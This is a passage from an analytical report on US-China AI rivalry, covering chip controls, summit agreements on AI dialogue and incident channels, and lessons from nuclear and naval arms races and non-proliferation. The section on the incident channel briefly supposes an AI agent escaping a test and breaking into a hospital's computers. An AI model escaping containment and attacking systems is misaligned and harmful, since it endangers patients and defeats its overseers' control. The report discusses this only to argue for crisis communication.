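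A common ceiling would be much better for China. If neither country could build a model more capable than today's best American one, Chinese developers could keep working until they caught up. But they would need enough chips, and Amodei's controls would make those harder to get.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a follower has another reason to be wary of a pause. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, a joint pause is worth 0.50 to each of two equal states. If one state is 0.2 behind, the pause is worth only 0.12 to that state, because the leader will still probably win. A wider gap also raises the level that *C*, the harm from losing control, must reach before the follower will keep to the pause, from 3.56 at a gap of 0.2 to 4.09 at 0.4. So chip controls that widen the gap make it safer for the United States to pause and harder to persuade China to join in.

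Chinese officials resented the controls long before September. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that some countries used talk of national security as a cover for restricting others' access to advanced technology. He probably wrote the article before Amodei's essay appeared, because a magazine published it on the same weekend. It is therefore better evidence of his views on chip controls than on slowing down, although The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, which summarises a *Washington Post* report, presents it as a response to the slowdown proposal. Business Standard reports that Chen has also called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, so he may believe that AI is dangerous and still distrust American motives.

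If American companies slowed down on their own, China would catch up, and Beijing would have little reason to complain. This suggests that Beijing mainly objects to the controls and to Americans writing the rules. OhmyNews interprets the Chinese reaction in much the same way.

China's suspicion is partly unfair to Amodei, who also asked his own industry to slow down somewhat and wrote that pacing AI globally would require Chinese cooperation. But under his plan, China would face the controls whether or not it cooperated. If the United States offered to ease some controls in return, China would have a reason to accept limits that inspectors could check. Easing controls would also give China more compute, which it could use to race if the deal collapsed. If Congress writes the controls into law, a president will find it harder to make such an offer.

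Trump has a similar suspicion about China. After meeting Xi in September, he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead (Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*).

### From Geneva to Washington

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

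That November, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Neither side gave up much, since no president is eager to hand over that decision, but the agreement does rule out an automated launch system.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. The meeting led to new boards for trade and investment, and probably to an agreement to hold talks on AI. On 9 September, before their next summit, China's commerce ministry said the two leaders had already agreed to a dialogue between their governments, OhmyNews reports. In the same statement, the ministry threatened to retaliate if Washington used distillation as an excuse to pressure Chinese companies.

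Later that month Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue between the two countries, although they had already discussed AI in Geneva.

The public statements at the Washington summit gave little sign of this work. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed with him. Hours later, Xi stood next to him and said that AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg sees a gap between what Trump's administration was saying in public and doing in private.

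On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Its fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls the first the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", where "super intelligence" means AI in general. Another exchange is due by November. Beijing made no immediate comment, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, but by the next day both governments had confirmed the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

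The two governments disagreed about the name. The White House claimed both had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American wording, and Beijing kept referring to a "China-US AI Dialogue". In Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), a reporter asked whether direct talks with Washington meant China had changed its mind about the UN. Guo replied that the UN should still be the main channel, but that China was also willing to talk to the United States.

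### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent made the most important claim about AI, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

He spoke loosely, first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". If the promise covers every decision, a drone could not pick its own target. If it covers only major operations, a general could approve an attack and leave AI to choose hundreds of targets. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* also asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

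China has not publicly confirmed the military part. According to the Chinese account reported in Global Times (2026), Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. He could have meant weapons, but the account doesn't mention them. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes what Bessent described.

On the same day, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a written declaration that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports. There was no similar text on military AI, which suggests that the presidents had agreed on a principle at most.

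On 20 November Trump made a broader claim, telling reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for it. This was a change of tone, since he had spent the autumn dismissing calls for regulation. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump also repeated his slogan about winning at the same press conference. In China's published account, Xi calls for more communication and coordination on safety, which is compatible with joint guardrails but is not a promise of any.

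### Fewer accidents, or a slower pace?

The agreements so far are meant to prevent accidents or stop them from turning into wars.

| What they discussed | American account | Chinese account | Would it limit the pace of AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human control of nuclear use (2024)** | In writing | In writing | No |
| **Regular talks on AI (September 2026)** | In writing, as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | Confirmed, as the "AI Dialogue" | No |
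| **Incident channel (September 2026)** | In writing | Confirmed | No |
| **Humans in military decisions (November 2026)** | Bessent, on television | General call for human control | No |
| **"Joint guardrails" (November 2026)** | Trump, at a press conference | General call for coordination on safety | Unknown |

None of the agreements with known terms caps compute, delays training or forbids any level of capability, so both countries could keep every promise in the table and still build superintelligence as fast as they liked. Bessent said that the military understanding would not affect competition, and that American labs needed to keep their lead. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

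The incident channel could still be valuable. If an American company's AI agent escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, China would see an attack coming from American servers and might retaliate. A quick message from Washington could explain what had happened and how to stop the agent. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, described a similar case to VOA, in which an accidental cyberattack shuts down a hospital.

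But Washington can pass on a warning only if it knows about the accident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a system that requires its big AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and technical staff would have to run the channel. No federal law yet requires American companies in general to report such incidents. Voluntary disclosure would be far too slow for a crisis. Google took four months to disclose its May break-ins.

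The two governments would also need shared definitions of terms such as "incident" and "loss of control". A threshold for warnings is of little use if American officials count an agent that breaks out of a test as an incident and Chinese officials count only attacks that cause damage. CICIR, a think tank under China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks. Since CICIR answers to the ministry, its proposal also suggests some interest in practical cooperation inside the part of the Chinese state most suspicious of Washington.

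Even with shared terms, trust would be a problem. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government that launched an attack could call it an accident, and the victim might not be able to tell quickly. An honest warning would also reveal something about what the sender's systems can do, so Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides protect the information they exchange.

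Talks about accidents could eventually make a slowdown more likely. If each government regularly heard about the other's failures, both might come to believe that losing control of AI was a real danger, and each could learn whether the other reported honestly. But a government that trusts the hotline to contain accidents may feel safer developing AI faster. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the Washington summit may be close to the most the two governments can agree on for now, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

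### The next meeting

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies. Gazeta.ru's *В США анонсировали проведение саммита G20 в Майами в 2026 году* (2026) gives the dates as 14 and 15 December, so there were no results to report as of early December. Sources quoted in Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) said American officials had cut back the G20's agenda by July and saw the summit mainly as a backdrop for the two presidents' meeting.

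Trade and chips will probably take up most of their time. The trade war truce expires on 10 January, and China has threatened countermeasures against the American chip rules of 16 November. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues that Beijing badly needs to stop further export controls and sees Trump as its best hope of doing so. Xi therefore has a reason to offer Trump something on AI safety, even if he cares more about chips.

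The Miami meeting could show whether "joint guardrails" will lead to specific commitments. A date for negotiations or a list of incidents that both countries must report would make accidents less dangerous. A shared limit on training or on using AI to improve AI would be the two governments' first agreement to slow the technology.

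## What do past arms races show?

Washington and Beijing each act on beliefs about the other that they cannot fully check. Governments in earlier arms races had the same problem, but historians can now compare those governments' beliefs with what their rivals were doing. Some rivals were barely competing, while others were working as hard as anyone had feared.

### The German bomb

Fear of a Nazi atomic bomb started the Manhattan Project. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and physicists such as Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi pressed for an American bomb so that Hitler would not have the only one. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl point out in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) that Germany was not racing to build one. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme. His armaments chief and nuclear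 physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project two months after Hitler's decision.

Belfield and Ruhl think the American scientists were right to push for the bomb given how little they knew. Failing to respond to a real German bomb would have been far worse than racing to beat one that didn't exist. Advocates of racing to superintelligence make the same argument, but it holds only if the race itself does little harm. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944, and Soviet spies stole its secrets, which helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb sooner.

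The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German atomic bomb, and it continued after that fear had faded. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project the next month, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July. By then the war with Japan had become the main reason to finish, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

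Belfield and Ruhl suggest that better intelligence about Germany's bomb program in 1942 could have delayed nuclear weapons. It might have, because the Americans had spent very little by then. By late 1944 they had built whole towns for the project, and learning that Germany was not close to a bomb hardly changed their plans.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, along with military leaders and some members of Congress, wanted to respond by developing the "Super", a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission said in a memorandum, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that one such bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

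The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met in October 1949 and opposed building the hydrogen bomb. The majority argued in Oppenheimer's *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* (1949) that the "extreme dangers to mankind" outweighed any military advantage. A Milestone Documents commentary on the report adds that nobody knew whether the hydrogen bomb would work, and that developing it would take resources from ordinary atomic bombs, which could already deter a Soviet attack. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who wrote a separate and stronger statement, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in renouncing the weapon.

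The committee asked for more than a slowdown. At Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing, a lawyer asked him whether the committee had opposed only a crash programme. "No. It opposed the program," he replied, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, though he said the committee had never meant its opposition to be permanent.

President Harry Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. He correctly believed that the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists had been working on one since the 1940s. They tested a bomb with thermonuclear fuel in August 1953, nine months after the first full-scale American test, and a more powerful two-stage design in 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design these weapons, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and would have kept working on the bomb.

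Even so, Herbert York, a physicist who had run one of the American weapons laboratories, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically right. York and Sakharov can both be correct. If atomic bombs were enough to deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb, the United States could have waited for signs of a Soviet test without losing much. The same argument applies to AI only if a country could safely be second to develop advanced AI. Fearon thinks a nuclear power could, but Aschenbrenner disagrees.

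No agreement stopped this race. Both countries got the weapon, and treaties limiting nuclear tests and arsenals came later.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched the first satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the CIA, compares American intelligence agencies' forecasts from February 1960 with what analysts eventually worked out.

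| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mid-1960** | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| **Mid-1961** | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| **Mid-1962** | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| **Mid-1963** | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. For mid-1963, the joint forecast was four or five times too high, and the Air Force's was seven times too high.

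Secrecy caused much of the error. By February 1960 the CIA had not identified a single ICBM launch site in the field. It could observe test flights, which gave reason for doubt. An outside panel had expected 20 to 30 tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August 1959 there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace, yet it still thought 400 to 500 missiles could be ready by late 1962.

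The analysts had so little to count that they tried to work out what Soviet planners would want. In the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, they calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would let Moscow devastate American bomber bases. They saw no sign of the crash programme this would take, so they predicted a smaller force, still large enough to threaten an attack. They assumed one missile factory for the low end of their range and two for the high end. They did not know that Moscow had decided to build only a few of its clumsy first ICBMs and wait for a better model.

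The armed services also had money at stake. The Army and Navy gave the lowest estimates of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961, while the Air Force, which ran America's ICBMs, gave by far the highest for later years and also predicted more Soviet bombers. The differences soon grew. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) record that in 1960 the Army and Navy expected 50 launchers by mid-1961 and the Air Force expected 200. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence but different assumptions, forecast Soviet ICBMs more accurately.

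Politicians made it harder to correct the mistake. In 1959 the defence secretary told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. When his successor said in January 1960 that there was no gap, Senator Lyndon Johnson summoned the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, and demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed. Johnson was a Democrat questioning a Republican administration in an election year, and that autumn John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap with Johnson as his running mate. The administration could not publish its best evidence without revealing how it spied on the Soviet Union.

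Satellite photographs then let analysts count. In September 1961, in the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they cut the number of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25 and forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963. The real number that year, 91, fell within their range. (Belfield and Ruhl, quoting Daniel Ellsberg, say that the 1961 estimate found exactly four ICBMs, but that figure comes from later analysis.)

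The Air Force still believed the Soviets had about 50 launchers, partly because it thought Moscow's aggressive foreign policy pointed to a substantial ICBM force. This reasoning appears in a fuller text of the National Intelligence Estimate (1961). It would be circular to then use the missiles as proof of Moscow's aggression.

The correction did not stop the American build-up, which eventually reached more than 1,000 ICBMs. The Soviet force also grew, to between 205 and 235 launchers in mid-1964, according to a later American estimate published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Some of that growth may have been a response to the American missiles, but Moscow had begun developing its better model in about 1958, before most of those missiles existed.

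American analysts had also been right about the Soviet build-up of medium-range missiles. In 1961 they confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers, most within range of targets in Europe. The country was arming fast, but mainly with weapons that could not reach the United States.

### Battleships before and after the First World War

In *Arms Races and the Decision to Go to War*, the historian Hew Strachan sees the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries as the great age of naval arms races. Britain and France competed at sea for decades after France launched the armoured warship *La Gloire* in 1859 and Britain replied with the iron-hulled *Warrior*. That race ended peacefully when the two countries settled their colonial disputes and began to worry more about Germany.

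Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz and Kaiser Wilhelm II began building a large German battle fleet in 1898. They believed that Britain would treat Germany with more respect if a naval war looked too risky. Instead, Britain built faster and moved closer to France and Russia. The British were right that Germany was competing with them, but in 1909 they wrongly feared that it was secretly building ahead of its published schedule. Some of the alarm came from Herbert Mulliner, who ran a company that made naval guns. The British government had planned to order four new battleships that year but ordered eight.

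Naval talks between Britain and Germany failed in 1912 because Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war. By then the naval race was already slowing, because Britain was winning it and Germany needed the money for its army. The war that began in 1914 grew out of a crisis in the Balkans. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary at the time, later argued that each side had read the other's weapons as a sign of hostility.

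After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began another naval race but stopped it by treaty. In Washington in 1922 they agreed to limit their battleship fleets to a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. They scrapped ships and, with a few exceptions, built no new battleships for ten years. Congress and the British government wanted to save money, and Japan could not have kept up with an American building programme. The Americans bargained hard over the ratio because their codebreakers were reading Japan's instructions to its delegates and knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept.

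The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which were unusually well suited to a treaty because they took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could watch. A country that cheated could not suddenly get ahead. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, however, and the navies began competing in those instead. Many Japanese officers resented that it allowed Japan a smaller battleship fleet than Britain or the United States. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits expired two years later.

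The 5:3 ratio is a precedent for a deal with China, which also suspects that a freeze would make its inferior position permanent. Japan accepted the smaller share partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific. Looser chip controls might similarly help persuade China to accept an AI agreement.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Political scientists have compared how often serious disputes between states became wars when both sides had been arming quickly beforehand and when they had not. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, found an enormous difference among the major powers. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, could not repeat the result for 1816 to 1970. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested several measures of arms races on several sets of disputes. The table gives one version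 of each later test.

| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without an arms race |
|---|---|---|
| **Wallace** | 23 of 28 disputes (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| **Diehl** | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| **Sample** | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Wallace's results are implausibly strong. He split the world wars into separate disputes between pairs of countries, so each war counted many times. He also scored each arms race by multiplying the two countries' rates of military growth. If one country's military grows at 20 percent a year and its rival's grows at 2 percent, the pair scores 40. If both grow at 6 percent, the pair scores only 36, even though it looks much more like a race.

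The difference Diehl found is small enough to be due to chance, but the one Sample found probably isn't. In her sample, 31 of 257 disputes became wars. If arms races made no difference, about six of the 53 disputes that followed one would have become wars, but 14 did. A gap that large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000. Sample also found that after many arms races that seemed to end peacefully, the countries involved fought each other within five years.

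An arms race that scared both sides out of having a dispute would never appear in these studies' data. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) therefore began with pairs of rivals between 1816 and 1993 and identified their arms races separately from their disputes. It still found that arms races made disputes and wars more likely, and it found no sign that they deterred either.

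It is harder to show that the arms race caused the war. Two governments that expect to fight will both buy weapons, so their hostility could explain both the arms race and the war. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample that researchers still had to find out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues modelled disputes and wars separately to deal with this problem, but no statistical model can fully measure the hostility between two governments.

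More recently, however, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) studied 161 countries over 75 years in *Military Spending and War* and found that higher military spending did not raise the risk of conflict in the short run. A 12 percent increase in spending was associated with a 2 percent lower chance of conflict ten years later. They think the true reduction may be larger, since governments that expect a war tend to spend more beforehand.

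Their working paper has not been peer reviewed, and most of the conflicts in it are civil wars. For pairs of countries, a joint increase of 11 percent went with a 5.3 percent lower chance of conflict after ten years, but only when they included indirect conflicts, such as one country backing the other's enemies. They found no significant effect on direct fighting. They also measured spending in general, while Sample and Gibler looked for rivals arming at the same time. Both results could therefore be true, since a stronger army might make a country safer even if two rivals are in more danger when each is rushing to outdo the other.

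For the United States and China, the safest reading is that an arms race is a warning sign of war, though in Sample's data about three quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars. Nearly all the wars in these studies began before both sides had nuclear weapons.

### Mistaken races and real ones

Belfield and Ruhl use the German bomb and the missile gap to warn against new claims of a race, including an AI race with China. They accept that China and Russia are real threats and that some sprints for new weapons are justified. They advise gathering more intelligence and being wary of alarmists when judging it.

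Their two examples are fair, but in both the fear was wrong. The hydrogen bomb would have fit their argument less well. In *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, Trachtenberg (2020), a former Pentagon official, recalls that in the 1970s the strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed the common view that the United States had driven the arms race with the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter showed that after overestimating Soviet missile numbers in the "missile gap", American forecasters underestimated for much of the 1960s how many ICBMs Moscow would build. Analysts may be slow to recognize a real threat soon after they have been embarrassed by exaggerating one.

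One article in War on the Rocks goes further, arguing that arms races do not cause war and that every war after a build-up happened because the victim was weak. The second claim is nearly impossible to disprove, since almost any country that is attacked will look too weak afterwards. But the worry about Taiwan is reasonable, because a government that holds back when its rival really is preparing to attack may invite the attack.

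A president who hears that China is racing to build advanced AI can't use the missile gap to decide whether that's true, but he can ask what evidence supports it. The bad forecasts of Soviet missile strength in 1960 relied on Soviet boasts and guesses about what the Soviets must want, while the much better forecast of 1961 relied on photographs of launch sites.

### What carries over to AI

Boasting is even easier with AI. Belfield and Ruhl cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could fake an AI advance and lead others to spend heavily trying to copy something that may be impossible. Khrushchev did much the same with missiles. Alibaba's talk of superintelligence might mislead Washington even though it was addressing customers.

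Americans could also repeat the mistake of assuming that a rival wants what they would want in its place. The Soviet Union put its early effort into missiles aimed at Europe, and China's published plans are mostly about spreading AI through its economy. An American analyst focused on superintelligence could mistake China's effort for a rush to build it.

In one way, Washington is much better informed than it was in 1960. American testers can download and measure many leading Chinese models, so they know the gap between released American and Chinese models to within a few months. They know far less about unreleased models, and almost nothing about what Beijing will want in three years.

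The biggest difference between AI and past arms races is that private companies lead AI development and sell the results. Only governments bought atomic bombs and battleships, so Truman could have stopped the hydrogen bomb by refusing to pay for it. To stop AI companies, a government would have to pass a law against something profitable. Even if China gave up on superintelligence, American companies would still have customers and investors who wanted better models. The Manhattan Project continued after losing its original purpose, even though it had no commercial customers.

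A treaty limiting AI would also require a greater sacrifice because AI has civilian value. The governments that signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922 saved money on ships they would rather not have built. A limit on frontier AI would save the companies some spending on chips, but the signatories would give up medicines, software and tax revenue as well as weapons. However, unlike Mulliner, who never asked the British government to order fewer battleships, Anthropic and OpenAI have asked the US government to help slow AI down.

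The statistics on arms races and war apply least well to AI. Rivals can easily see that a new battleship is meant for war, but a new data centre may have only civilian customers. Commercial investment in AI should therefore alarm a rival less than the same spending on weapons. A crash programme run by the US military would remove that ambiguity, and Beijing would have good reason to see it as a threat, as Germany's neighbours saw the Kaiser's fleet.

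## What does the record of nuclear non-proliferation show?

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. The offer failed, and the world's stock of nuclear weapons grew for another 40 years. Yet most of the countries that considered building a bomb stopped before they had one, and nearly every state has now promised not to try.

### The offer of 1946

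Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. He told the other delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

Baruch's plan was a harsher version of one that Robert Oppenheimer and other advisers had written for the State Department that March. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the advisers did not think inspections alone would be enough, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would end up with all of them if the scheme collapsed.

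Baruch left most mining and refining to private companies. He added swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted to stop Security Council members from vetoing it. The advisers had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan of his own.

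| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| **First step** | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| **American bombs** | The United States gives them up in the last stage | The United States destroys them within three months |
| **Enforcement** | An international authority and punishment without a veto | Each country's own laws, with the Security Council veto intact |

Each plan asked the other side to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required Moscow to reveal the locations of its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs it could use against them. Washington could then have abandoned the plan having given up almost nothing. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs and trust Moscow not to build any.

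Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, thought the American plan was unfair. He said the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and the plan required it to show both at once. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the United States could keep making bombs through most of the process.

Better drafting might not have solved this problem, because one country had the bomb and the other did not. Inspections thorough enough to rule out a secret Soviet programme would also have given American bombers a list of targets. The veto, which Baruch argued about at length, mattered much less. If a major power broke the treaty, the others could stop it only by threatening war, and they could do that without a vote.

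Neither government strongly wanted a deal. Truman was interested early in 1946 but gave up by the middle of the year as he grew more worried about Soviet foreign policy. Baruch preferred no deal to a compromise. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. By the autumn both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

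American officials also expected their monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, but it needed only four. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up in about four years, but Groves controlled the secret information and could dismiss his critics as ignorant. A government that expects to stay far ahead for 20 years has little reason to bargain. Trump's claim that the United States leads China in AI "by a lot" could similarly discourage bargaining.

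The physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to tell Stalin about the bomb and start negotiating before it was ready. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better timing or clearer policy would have produced a deal. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. In their view, a deal would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two countries of equal strength. They admit that historians know less about the Soviet side and that one episode cannot prove much.

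*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, takes the failure as a sign that countries resist giving up sovereignty even for their own good. But the Soviet Union objected more specifically to who would be exposed first. In talks on an AI treaty, Chinese negotiators could repeat *Pravda*'s question almost word for word if Washington asked China to list its data centres in the first stage and offered to ease chip controls in the last. They would have less to fear than Stalin did, because China is months behind the United States in AI and already has nuclear weapons.

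### What changed by 1968

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union could destroy the United States, and both governments worried about who would get the bomb next. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. The treaty was also much easier for them to accept than Baruch's plan, because it set no date by which either had to give up any bombs.

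The NPT opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. It let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, but they promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to get any. In return, those members kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked that they did not divert it to weapons.

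Treaty members also get a promise from their neighbours not to build the bomb. Many countries would rather not have the bomb as long as their rivals don't have it either, a situation called a trust dilemma. A treaty can keep all of them from starting a weapons programme by making each more confident that the others will hold back.

The promise was easier to keep because bombs need rare materials and special equipment. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common rules for selling nuclear equipment. The two superpowers were rivals on most other issues, but they shared an interest in this one because both lost influence when another country got the bomb.

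The United States and the Soviet Union also put pressure on their own allies. Moscow promised China a sample atomic bomb in the 1950s but cancelled the offer in 1959, five years before China tested its own. Washington promised to defend West Germany with American nuclear weapons and pressed it to sign the NPT, which it did in 1969. The threat of losing American protection later worked on other allies.

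### From four nuclear powers to nine

In March 1963, when four countries had tested a nuclear weapon, President Kennedy told reporters there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In 1975 there were six, or seven with India, which called its 1974 test peaceful. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts nine today: the original five plus India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

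*Risky Business*, by NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, credits the NPT and its related institutions with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear powers. That probably gives the treaty too much credit, because Kennedy was warning about what could happen without a greater effort, and many countries that could have built a bomb had little desire for one.

It is more useful to count the countries that looked into building a bomb. Philipp Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) lists about 30. Ten of them succeeded, counting South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons. Roughly two thirds stopped before they had a bomb. Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2003) similarly counts nearly 20 countries that gave up the effort. The numbers vary because researchers differ on whether a few scientists writing a study for the defence ministry count as a programme.

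### Why countries stop

Scott Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) gives three models, each of which explains why countries start weapons programmes and why they stop. In the security model, a country builds a bomb because it faces a serious threat, and stops if the threat fades or an ally offers protection. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers and politicians who would benefit from a bomb push for one, and the programme ends when they lose influence. In the norms model, a country builds a bomb because it sees one as the mark of a modern state, and may give it up when respectable states are expected not to want one.

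Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) also explains nuclear choices by how a country's rulers stay in power. Leaders who depend on exports and foreign investment tend to avoid the bomb because it would put both at risk. Leaders who rely on protected industries and nationalism have less to lose by pursuing it.

Francis Gavin puts more weight on the United States, arguing in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) that stopping other countries, including friendly ones, from getting the bomb has been a central American aim since 1945. The United States used treaties, security guarantees, arms sales, sanctions and threats of force to do it.

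Nicholas Miller explains in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) why sanctions look less effective than they are. Suppose ten countries consider building a bomb, and the threat of American sanctions deters eight. The other two go ahead and refuse to stop when they are sanctioned. Every sanction imposed has then failed, even though the threat deterred most of the countries. Miller finds that countries dependent on the United States became less likely to start a nuclear weapons programme after Congress made the threat credible in the late 1970s.

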